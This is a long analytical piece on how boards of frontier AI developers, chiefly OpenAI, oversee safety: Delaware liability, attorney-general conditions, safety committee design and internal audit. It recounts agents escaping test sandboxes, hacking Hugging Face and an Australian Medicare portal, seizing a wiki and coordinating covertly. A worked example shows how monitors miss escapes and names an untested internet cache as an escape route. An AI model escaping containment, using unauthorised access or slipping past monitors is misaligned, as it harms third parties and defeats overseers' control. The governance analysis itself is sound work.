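Suppose a developer covered by SB 53 has promised in its framework that agents being tested cannot reach the internet. In March the board reads that an agent escaped through a badly configured server and copied some files. Managers say they will fix the server. In June the board reads that another agent escaped by the same route because engineers had postponed the repair to avoid slowing a training run. The minutes of both meetings record that the board received the report and then discussed the launch schedule. In September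 a third agent escapes the same way and disables a hospital's records system. The company pays $400 million to settle the resulting claims.

A shareholder who sues the directors can't claim that they had no reporting system, because the reports reached them. The shareholder must claim that they ignored warnings. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), the Boeing ruling requires a warning that made the need for action clear, a conscious failure to act on it, and a close connection with the harm. The March report would probably not be enough, since managers had promised a repair and directors may rely on them in good faith. The June report is much more damaging, because the directors learned from it that nobody had made the repair, and why.

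At this early stage, a judge may infer from the lack of any record in the minutes that the directors did not discuss the matter, although the minutes do not prove it. The promise in the framework also helps the shareholder, because it means the June report described a continuing breach of SB 53. The claim would therefore have a good chance of surviving a motion to dismiss, and most directors would then want to settle. Without the promise, the directors could reply that they had accepted a security risk, as in the SolarWinds case, and the result would be much less certain.

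If the board had ordered the tests to stop in June until the repair was done, and had recorded the order, the claim would probably fail even if the repair turned out to be faulty. An order that nobody followed up would protect the directors less. In *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), an electric-vehicle company's audit committee had met but failed to act on years of warnings from its auditors. The court refused to accept the appearance of oversight as enough.

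Warnings can also concern the monitoring itself. Law professor Pierluigi Matera argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that directors who rely on AI to detect problems must respond to signs that the AI is missing them, and that a fall in the number of alerts can be as worrying as a rise. This matters for a developer that uses one model to monitor another. If the monitor raised no alarm when the agents escaped, the directors should have asked why.

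### What public benefit status adds

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their boards decide how much weight to give shareholders and the public interest, as The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* points out. Delaware's statute protects that decision if the directors were informed and had no personal interest in it, unless no sensible person would have approved it. Public benefit status is therefore most useful to directors who want to be careful. If an investor sues them for delaying a profitable model, they can cite the company's public purpose in their defence.

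Under Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, shareholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests only if the plaintiffs together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth of stock if that is less. Ordinary oversight claims have no such threshold. Anthropic's shareholders can reach $2 million with about 24,100 shares at the offer price of $83, which is easy for a pension fund. As long as OpenAI Group remains unlisted, its investors need the full 2%, or $20 billion worth of stock if the company is worth $1 trillion.

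Directors must consider the interests of people whom a model might harm, but those people can't sue over how the directors balance those interests against others. They can sue the company for an injury it causes, but only after the harm has occurred, and such a suit doesn't test how the directors made their decision.

### What shareholders can see

Shareholders need evidence before they can sue, and in Delaware they get most of it by demanding company records under section 220 of the corporation law. Before 2025, courts sometimes let them see emails and text messages as well as formal papers. Delaware narrowed that access in March 2025. *New Day, New Rules* (Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello, 2026) says that the legislature wanted to make the law more predictable and limit excessive litigation. Akerman (2025) notes that companies had also threatened to move to Texas or Nevada.

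Shareholders can now normally obtain a fixed list of records, including board and committee minutes, the materials directors received, and annual financial statements. Mondaq's *Delaware's New DGCL Section 220 Amendments* adds that a demand must describe its purpose and the records sought "with reasonable particularity". The company can require confidentiality. It can also insist that the judge read each document in full, so that shareholders cannot quote only the damaging parts. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025) predicts that this will help companies defeat oversight claims, but finds that shareholders can still easily show a proper purpose for inspecting records.

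Managers write most of what directors read, so they now have considerable influence over what shareholders can find. Shareholders will usually be unable to get an engineer's message that a test environment is leaking unless someone puts it in the board's papers. A company that keeps no minutes can still be ordered to produce records, however. In the first ruling on the amended law, in December 2025, the magistrate ordered the company, Unation, to produce the nearest equivalents where formal records did not exist, according to A&O Shearman's *Court Of Chancery Issues First Decision Interpreting Amended Section 220* (2026). Unation had failed to appear and lost by default, so nobody argued the other side and the ruling carries limited weight.

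In a case about Paramount, Delaware's Supreme Court held by three votes to two that shareholders who demand company records can rely on evidence that emerges after the demand only in exceptional circumstances, according to Skadden's *Insights* (2026). A shareholder who demands records after a vague rumour of an incident, then reads the details in a newspaper a month later, may therefore have to make a new demand. Directors have their own, much wider right to see records.

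Texas gives SpaceX's directors more protection. Under a 2025 law, a listed Texas company can require shareholders to own up to 3% of its stock before they sue on its behalf, or $30 billion of stock at a company worth $1 trillion. Shareholders who inspect records generally can't see emails or text messages unless the company used them to carry out an action. At companies covered by the law, a shareholder who sues the directors must prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. Ignoring a warning about a lawful but dangerous model would rarely meet that standard.

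In Nevada, where Musk founded xAI, directors also owe damages only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. Nevada's rules matter less now that SpaceX has absorbed xAI, because outside investors hold shares in SpaceX, a Texas company. xAI also shows how little a public-benefit promise can bind a company. It began as a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's public benefit corporation, and had given up that status by May 2024.

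### The conditions that two attorneys general set for OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit with no shareholders, so public officials are the main enforcers of its directors' duties. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state. Both agreed not to object to OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring in return for commitments.

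The most important of these requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests. That is much stricter than the balancing that public benefit status requires. The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the Foundation and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the Group's safety and security actions.

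Directors must follow the mission on safety, so its wording affects their duty. The Conversation reported that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its latest tax filing. But the memorandum refers to the mission in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, so changing the tax filing does not by itself change the directors' duty.

Both states' texts give the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint the Group's directors, but neither describes the power to remove them as "sole." This wording is consistent with the critics' narrower reading of the removal right.

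California has the more detailed means of enforcement. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the Group's mission, a weakening of its own right to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of state. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the major transactions among these. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet state officials twice a year, and the Group's senior executives must be available every quarter. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent. Neither state's text requires advance notice of a dangerous release or a report after an incident.

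A year later, the advocacy site *OpenAI Report Card* judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. The Foundation needed a second director who was not also on the Group's board, and Christiano joined about six weeks before the deadline. California's text requires a "current" Foundation director to serve only there, which could mean that someone already on both boards should have left the Group's. Delaware's text requires only that two directors serve solely on the Foundation's board, and Christiano's appointment satisfies that.

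When the states approved the restructuring, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen raised a broader objection, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman is a counterexample, though its reversal within five days supports his point.

### Lawsuits and investigations in 2026

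Shareholders have so far done little to test how boards oversee dangerous AI. The closest case is a suit against Alphabet's directors, which Eslinger (2026) reported in November in *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. The plaintiff accuses them of ignoring warnings that Google was unlawfully training its models on creative works, images and voice recordings. Existing law covers copyright and biometric privacy, so claims about them fit the duty of oversight better than claims about a model's ability to find security flaws.

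Most other plaintiffs have sued the companies rather than their directors. Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a California court to stop five companies from developing more advanced models. Granting any of these requests would restrict development directly, whatever the boards had decided.

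State officials responded separately to the Hugging Face break-in. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a letter in which 15 states, not including Delaware or California, told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show they were safe.

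Delaware has since opened its own investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2 November 2026). A subpoena can obtain emails and internal messages that shareholders would struggle to get under the amended section 220. Delaware's attorney general can also ask, on the public's behalf, whether the Foundation's directors did their duty, which no OpenAI investor has standing to do.

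## Setting up a safety committee that can stop work

Attorneys general and shareholders mostly act after something has gone wrong. A board's safety committee can act earlier if it has the power to stop work and learns of a reason to use it in time. The best-known example at a frontier developer is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which did not have the power to stop work when it was created.

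### From advice to a veto at OpenAI

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, six months after Altman's dismissal and return. Altman was one of the four directors who led it. OpenAI also put five senior employees on the committee, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness (the work of testing models for dangerous capabilities) (OpenAI, 2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes, so several members were reviewing processes they ran.

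In September 2024 the board replaced this group with four directors who didn't work for the company. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The others were Adam D'Angelo; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee had gained the authority to delay launches. But according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee would exercise this authority "along with the full board", which left unclear who would decide if the two disagreed.

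The October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general strengthened the committee, which can now halt a release and should have a contractual right to approve the company's safety and security actions. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes testimony that Kolter gave in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", that it had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. That is encouraging, but the public doesn't know which models he meant or why the committee wanted to wait. The testimony also doesn't show what would happen if managers refused a request.

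### The charter

A committee's charter sets out its powers, so anyone who can amend the charter can weaken the committee. Directors can pass and correct a board resolution quickly, but they can also repeal it the week before a launch. A contract is harder to change because the other party has to agree, and an agreement with a state official involves someone from outside the company. OpenAI has moved from board resolutions towards contracts and agreements with state officials. A company starting from scratch could put the power to halt work in the document that is hardest to change and leave the procedures to a resolution.

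The charter also has to define what the committee covers. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that the SSC's concerns cover "the entire swath of safety and security issues", from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm users' mental health. A remit this broad allows for unforeseen dangers, but it also gives managers room to argue that a particular decision is commercial, and it gives a handful of part-time directors a lot to read. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not explained what it counts as a safety and security matter, or published the contract behind the approval right. The campaign asks, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. A charter could avoid most such arguments by listing the decisions that always go to the committee and adding a general clause for the rest.

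Another choice is whether to give the committee only a veto, which lets work continue until the directors object, or a right of approval, which holds work until they agree. A veto suits decisions that come up every week, but it fails when the directors hear about the work too late or can't make up their minds. A right of approval makes managers present their evidence before work proceeds, though busy directors may start approving things out of fatigue.

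OpenAI's documents differ on the SSC's role. The 2025 agreements promise an effective right of approval. But under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, executives approve or reject safeguards recommended by the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, and the SSC "provides oversight of these decisions". OpenAI last updated that framework in April 2025, before the agreements. Employees who follow it would take a decision to the executives and might treat the SSC as a later reviewer.

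### Release, training and internal use

A veto over releases is the simplest power to give a safety committee, because a release has a date, managers are already collecting evidence for it, and a delay leaves the model intact. But a release veto does not cover testing, which is when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Not For Private Gain's chronology shows that OpenAI employees decided at each step whether to continue. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious agent activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began the following weekend. The campaign found no public information on whether the SSC knew about any of this.

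A safety committee can write the rules for stopping work in advance and leave the stopping to staff. For example, it could require the engineer on duty to halt any test in which an agent reaches the internet without permission, and let only the committee decide when to restart. There are good arguments against giving directors power over training, but they are much weaker under this arrangement. Training runs last for months and engineers change them daily, a stop can leave very expensive chips idle, and many alarms turn out to be false. Directors who decided each case would also be managing the company.

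Under that rule, the evaluation would probably have stopped by 27 June, and the team that wanted the results would not have decided alone to resume it. The rule would still have depended on people understanding what they saw, and some employees who noticed agents exchanging messages as early as May had not understood what it meant.

The committee's charter needs to cover internal use explicitly, because a company may use a model for its own coding and research long before releasing it to customers. OpenAI's two frameworks differ on this point. The *Preparedness Framework* covers models used internally and, for the most dangerous level of capability, also requires safeguards during development. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* mostly covers models deployed outside the company. OpenAI uses the newer framework to comply with California's SB 53,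 so breaking the *Preparedness Framework*'s stricter commitments carries no statutory penalty.

The SSC's formal power over training is uncertain. Its oversight covers model development as well as deployment, but the public texts mention halting only for releases. Continuing a risky training run may count as a safety and security action that needs the committee's approval. The unpublished contract would probably settle the question.

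Someone must also be able to carry out an order to stop. About 1,200 agents took part in the improvised message exchange before the Hugging Face attack, and the company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, which its *Safety* news page describes as "a new way to track and stop AI workloads". Directors should know who can operate such a tool at any hour, and whether that person needs anyone's permission.

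### Independence and expertise

A safety committee loses little by leaving executives out, because they can brief it and answer its questions without having a vote. The argument for including them is that they know the systems best. OpenAI put executives on its safety committee in 2024 but ended the arrangement within four months.

Committee members also need protection from removal. The Federal Trade Commission's 2019 privacy settlement with Facebook required the company to create a privacy committee of independent directors, chosen by an independent nominating committee and removable only by a supermajority of the board. A safety committee at a founder-controlled company could use the same rules, since its members would otherwise depend for their seats on the founder they might have to overrule.

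The SSC is only partly independent of OpenAI Group, because D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are also directors there. They may have voted for a launch schedule before they judge whether it is safe. If the committee's membership hasn't changed, these three outnumber Kolter and Paul Christiano, who sit only on the Foundation's board.

Kolter and Christiano are also the committee's AI researchers. Kolter has studied ways to bypass language models' safeguards. Christiano helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback and, Raj reports, worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. Unlike most directors, researchers can tell when a test was too easy. But they may share the blind spots of their field, and the other members may defer to them. A former general and a lawyer are more likely to ask who had the authority to restart a test, which was the question that mattered in the Hugging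 Face case.

Christiano is unusually explicit about the danger. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He called these numbers subjective and wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He also asked outsiders to judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can't yet judge the committee that way because they see almost none of its decisions.

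### Staff, money and meetings

The SSC's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff to oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the Group is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a grantmaking organisation. The Group must lend the Foundation people and resources free of charge, but the agreement covering this has not been published.

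Employees borrowed from the company know its systems and can start work at once, but they later return to managers who set their pay, so they have a reason to soften their criticism. Permanent committee staff have less to fear from those managers, but they need time to learn how the company works and can fall behind if engineers stop talking to them. The best arrangement is probably a small permanent team that can call on the company's engineers.

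OpenAI could easily afford specialist staff for the committee. The OpenAI Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year on philanthropic work, and twenty specialists at $1 million each would cost 2% of that. Finding twenty suitable people who don't already work for a developer may be harder. The committee's budget should also include computing power, so that its staff can rerun tests instead of reading about them.

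Meeting every month or two is enough for reviewing policies but not for handling emergencies. Boeing's safety committee, which helped its directors in court, met about every six weeks. A committee on that schedule could have missed everything from the responders' advice on 27 June to the attack two weeks later. The charter therefore needs an emergency procedure. It could let any two members stop work for three days, within which the full committee must confirm or lift the stop. If the members can't agree on a meeting, the work should stay stopped, because a stop that lapsed by default would give managers a reason to be hard to reach.

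### Conflicts of interest

Christiano advises the US government on technology while he serves on the SSC. The government buys AI models, tests them and may regulate them, so his advice could affect OpenAI's business. He could also learn a competitor's secrets through that work. The usual remedy is recusal, which means leaving the discussion and the vote. His personal statement explains why he joined but doesn't list which matters he will recuse himself from.

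A workable recusal list would cover both jobs. As a government adviser, he would stay out of OpenAI's contracts, any investigation of the company, and decisions that depend on its competitors' confidential information. At OpenAI, he would stay out of its sales to the government and its response to official inquiries. He should still take part in ordinary model reviews, because the committee needs him for those.

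The difficult case is a government test that finds a dangerous capability in an unreleased OpenAI model. If Christiano advised the testers, he would be judging work he had helped with. If he leaves the room, the committee loses one of its two researchers when it has a technical finding to interpret. He could explain the finding to the other members and leave the vote to them, and the minutes could record that he did so.

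Other directors have conflicts too. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan AI, which sells security testing for AI models, so he should not help choose who tests OpenAI's models. According to Not For Private Gain, David Vélez and Robin Vince run companies that are prominent enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website. Neither is known to sit on the SSC, but both serve on the Foundation's board, which the SSC is a committee of.

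### Decisions and dissent

Lawyers often advise boards to keep short minutes, because shareholders and prosecutors may read them. Directors may also speak more freely if nobody writes down who said what. But short minutes can hurt even careful directors in court, and later members cannot tell from them whether an old warning came true.

A useful record lists the evidence the members read, the options they considered, the votes, the reasons and any dissent. Hazardous findings can go in a separate annex that fewer people can read.

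California's lawsuit shows why OpenAI's directors may need such a record. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the Foundation and the Group, alleging that they endangered and misled the public. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. If the case goes ahead, the committee's papers could show whether its members had heard of all of these incidents, only the 27 disclosed, or fewer.

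Employees' dissent matters as much as directors', because the people who write the evidence know where it is weak. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote to the SSC. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had co-led the company's work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they acted in good faith and within the company's norms, and warn that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns.

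The letter gives one side of a dispute, and the committee can't settle every personnel matter. But it can see, without deciding who was right, that frightened authors will write more reassuring documents. Managers could be required to notify the committee before dismissing anyone who has signed a safety case in the past year, so that the committee could hear from that person directly. Letting the committee block the dismissal would go too far, because it would protect people who had really broken the rules.

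### Other ways to divide the responsibility

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the first decision on whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. They shared the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the board approved changes to the policy after consulting the trust. Giving executives the first decision leaves it to people who understand the evidence and can act the same day, but directors who disagree have to overrule a chief executive who has already decided.

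Version 3 of Anthropic's policy took effect in February 2026. It introduced regular risk reports, in which Anthropic assesses its safeguards and the dangers of its models, and it dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards fell short. Directors who want to stop a model can no longer point to that promise. They have to argue that the risk is too high, which is a harder case to make against the managers who wrote the report.

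The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) has the most detailed scheme. It is a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Signatories have to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models:

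| Responsibility | Who can hold it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages the risk | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body |
| Managing the risk and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create it, such as research or product development |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | A senior executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer |
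| Giving assurance that the process is adequate | Internal audit or a similar function, with outside examiners where appropriate |

The third row addresses a weakness of the White House Accord, which lets the same internal team check the controls and be responsible for fixing them. The Code also asks companies to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Code does not require the overseeing body to have a veto, so a committee that can only ask questions would comply.

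Since the Accord, the clearest public steps by its signatories have involved outside examiners. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The company said the work supports its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic had already pledged to admit embedded examiners.

Some signatories could assign the Accord's fourth layer to a board committee they already have. To settle a shareholder suit over antitrust, for example, Alphabet agreed in 2025 to create a risk and compliance committee. An existing committee has staff and a meeting schedule, but AI safety would compete with everything else on its agenda.

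### From safety case to verdict

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a given training run or deployment is acceptably safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it doesn't claim to have reached that standard. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines are based on alignment training, containment and monitoring, and don't cover internal or external deployment.

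Several groups may handle the evidence before it reaches a director. According to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, under OpenAI's original 2023 framework a preparedness team evaluated the models and the Safety Advisory Group, whose members the chief executive appointed for one-year terms, reviewed the results. It is now less clear who evaluates the models. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains. A committee should at least know who wrote the document it is reviewing and who can dismiss its writers.

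Suppose a developer wants to continue a reinforcement-learning run for three more weeks. In its safety case, the developer claims that the agents will not cause serious harm outside the sandbox, the sealed environment where they work. It makes three supporting claims: the training hasn't rewarded agents for breaking rules, the sandbox will contain them, and a monitoring system will catch any agent that tries to escape. The monitor caught 94 of the 100 escape attempts that engineers staged to test it. The executives recommend approving the extension.

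The committee's staff begin with the monitor. If agents make 50 real attempts during the three weeks, and the monitor has a 94% chance of catching each one independently, it has about a 5% chance (0.94⁵⁰) of catching them all. On average it would miss three. The engineers also invented the staged attempts, so real agents may try something nobody tested.

The argument therefore depends mainly on the sandbox. The staff find that the company's testers attacked the sandbox but not a shared internet cache through which agents download software. Agents could escape through the cache even if everything else worked.

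One director wants to hold the run until the monitor improves. The others answer that even a monitor that catches 99% of attempts would have about a 40% chance of missing at least one in 50, so closing the route through the cache would do more good. The committee votes four to one to let the run continue once testers have attacked the cache and engineers have fixed the flaws the testers find. Someone outside the engineering team must confirm the fixes. The approval expires after three weeks, or immediately if any agent makes an unauthorised connection. The committee records the dissenting director's reasons so that her colleagues can consult them if the monitor fails.

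The committee could reach this verdict without designing a sandbox, but it had to identify the claim that the case most depended on and insist that somebody test it. It also had to receive the case before the run continued, because by the time of a review three weeks later, the company would already have taken the risk.

### The pauses of 2026 and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026. In August, after the Hugging Face attack and a finding that its Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, it paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned frontier run, which it restarted on 28 August. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that many research projects related to Astra or cybersecurity would stay paused until they met a tougher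 security standard.

In September an agent in a training run got past the controls on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training, testing and tool-using work with its most capable models. A few days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

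These decisions show that OpenAI will stop work even when it loses a lot by doing so, but not that the SSC made it stop. The Free Press Journal's account of the August pauses attributes them to the company and doesn't mention the committee. OpenAI did say that the SSC would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but that is a review after the event. The two formal requests for delay in Kolter's testimony can't concern any of these decisions, because he testified in May, before OpenAI made them.

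OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* of 18 November describes the company's procedures and mentions the pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra. Under these procedures, the Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about risk, and the SSC oversees them. The procedures don't establish whether the SSC ordered the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, approved it beforehand or heard about it afterwards.

Outsiders would learn more about the committee from the restarts than from the stops. After a public embarrassment, managers have their own reasons to halt work, and a committee that agrees with them adds little. When managers want to resume, their interests and the committee's are more likely to differ. OpenAI could publish the date the SSC reviewed the August restart, the conditions it set and the vote, without revealing how Astra works.

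## Getting safety information to the directors

A safety committee can stop a training run only if someone tells it that something is wrong. The first people to notice are usually engineers several levels below the executives who brief the directors. Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, some employees saw signs of trouble, and at least two warned senior executives.

### Where bad news gets stuck

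Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that a team at OpenAI noticed in late May 2026 that models under test had reached the open internet. The tests continued, and OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report about two other employees who had emailed top executives months before the attack. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. By their account, the executives answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time, and nobody added safeguards. The reporters saw the messages, but the public doesn't know whether any director did.

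Safety information can also fail to reach directors because it fits no category. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki site in the spring and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. In its August technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI acknowledged that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. If the safety and security teams report to the top separately, each can assume that the other is handling an unusual event.

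The last step is for executives to pass the information to the board. They may tell directors only what they think the board wants to hear (Schuett (2023), *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*). Directors can't detect an omission just by knowing the executive well. In May 2024 OpenAI's new directors wrote that in six months of nearly daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" (D'Cruze (2024), *OpenAI board defends CEO Sam Altman against allegations made by former members*). They may have been right, but to be sure they would have needed another source to check what he told them.

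### The three lines

Many companies give their directors that other source through the three-lines model, which is especially common in finance. The first line is the people who do the work and are responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists in areas such as security or compliance, who help the first line, monitor it and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, a team independent of those it checks, which tests whether controls work and reports to the board.

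At a frontier developer, the researchers who run a hacking test would be the first line, and the security staff who set the rules for the test environment and watch the alerts would be the second. An internal auditor, who would do neither job, might pick twenty recent tests, check the network logs for any agent that had connected to the internet, and compare her findings with what the security staff had told the board. If agents had escaped in three of the tests and the board had heard of none, the directors would learn about the escapes and also that their regular reports were unreliable.

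According to Schuett, the chief risk officer tells the directors how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells them how far they can trust the chief risk officer's reports.

Schuett argues that AI developers need internal audit because their risks are hard to assess and the people who build a model often evaluate it too. Auditors could check whether the company tests for the right capabilities, challenge reassuring interpretations of the results, and find out whether staff follow the intent of the safety framework or only meet its formal requirements. Pausing a model is expensive, so everyone involved has a reason to conclude that its safeguards are adequate. Schuett also suggests that worried employees could take their concerns to internal audit, which is independent of management but can still handle the company's secrets.

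When he wrote, none of the leading AI developers appeared to have an internal audit function, so his evidence comes from other industries. Studies in those industries have linked internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but companies that set up good audit teams may also be better run in other ways.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit has limits. It slows work down, and executives who fear its findings may resist it. They can also gain informal influence over the auditors, even if the auditors formally report to the board. The results depend on the people doing the audits, and few candidates know both auditing and AI. He recommends also using outside examiners, since they are further from management's influence. The board can also limit that influence by having the safety committee, rather than the chief executive, appoint the head of internal audit and set that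 person's pay.

According to Schuett's earlier *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), large technology companies already have internal auditors and need to teach some of them about AI, while research labs usually lack an internal audit team and have to create one. The White House Accord's internal team only partly fills this gap, because it must also make sure problems are fixed.

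A new audit team can't examine everything at once. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of the model, of the systems around it (such as access controls, logging and incident response), and of governance. Model audits delay releases the most and go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around the model's safeguards. Audits of the surrounding systems stay useful for longer and mostly don't delay releases.

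The Hugging Face attack is a good argument for starting audits with the systems around the models. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so their skill was not itself a failure. The containment and monitoring failed, and an auditor with a background in ordinary computer security could have examined both.

Gomez and colleagues also cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a company that audits once a year could release three models between audits. They see advantages in a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists, because the company can then give each specialist only the secrets the task requires. The committee also needs to hear about incidents as they happen, because even quarterly audits are too slow for dealing with an escaped AI agent.

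### What OpenAI knew, and when

OpenAI's responders opened a security incident on 5 July 2026, after agents crashed an internal server. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged other unusual activity by agents, and on 20 July investigators traced the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's own models. They contacted Hugging Face that day, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

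Reading the victim's announcement had not been enough for OpenAI to recognise the work of its own agents.

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It obtained non-public data, though OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. OpenAI notified the Australian government on 10 September, about 12 weeks later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

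Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence of events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of old test and training runs. The company finally emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

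The 84 days include two delays with different causes. Up to 55 days passed before OpenAI knew about the breach, and better monitoring might have shortened that time. At least 29 more days passed between its internal record and its email. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information" (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

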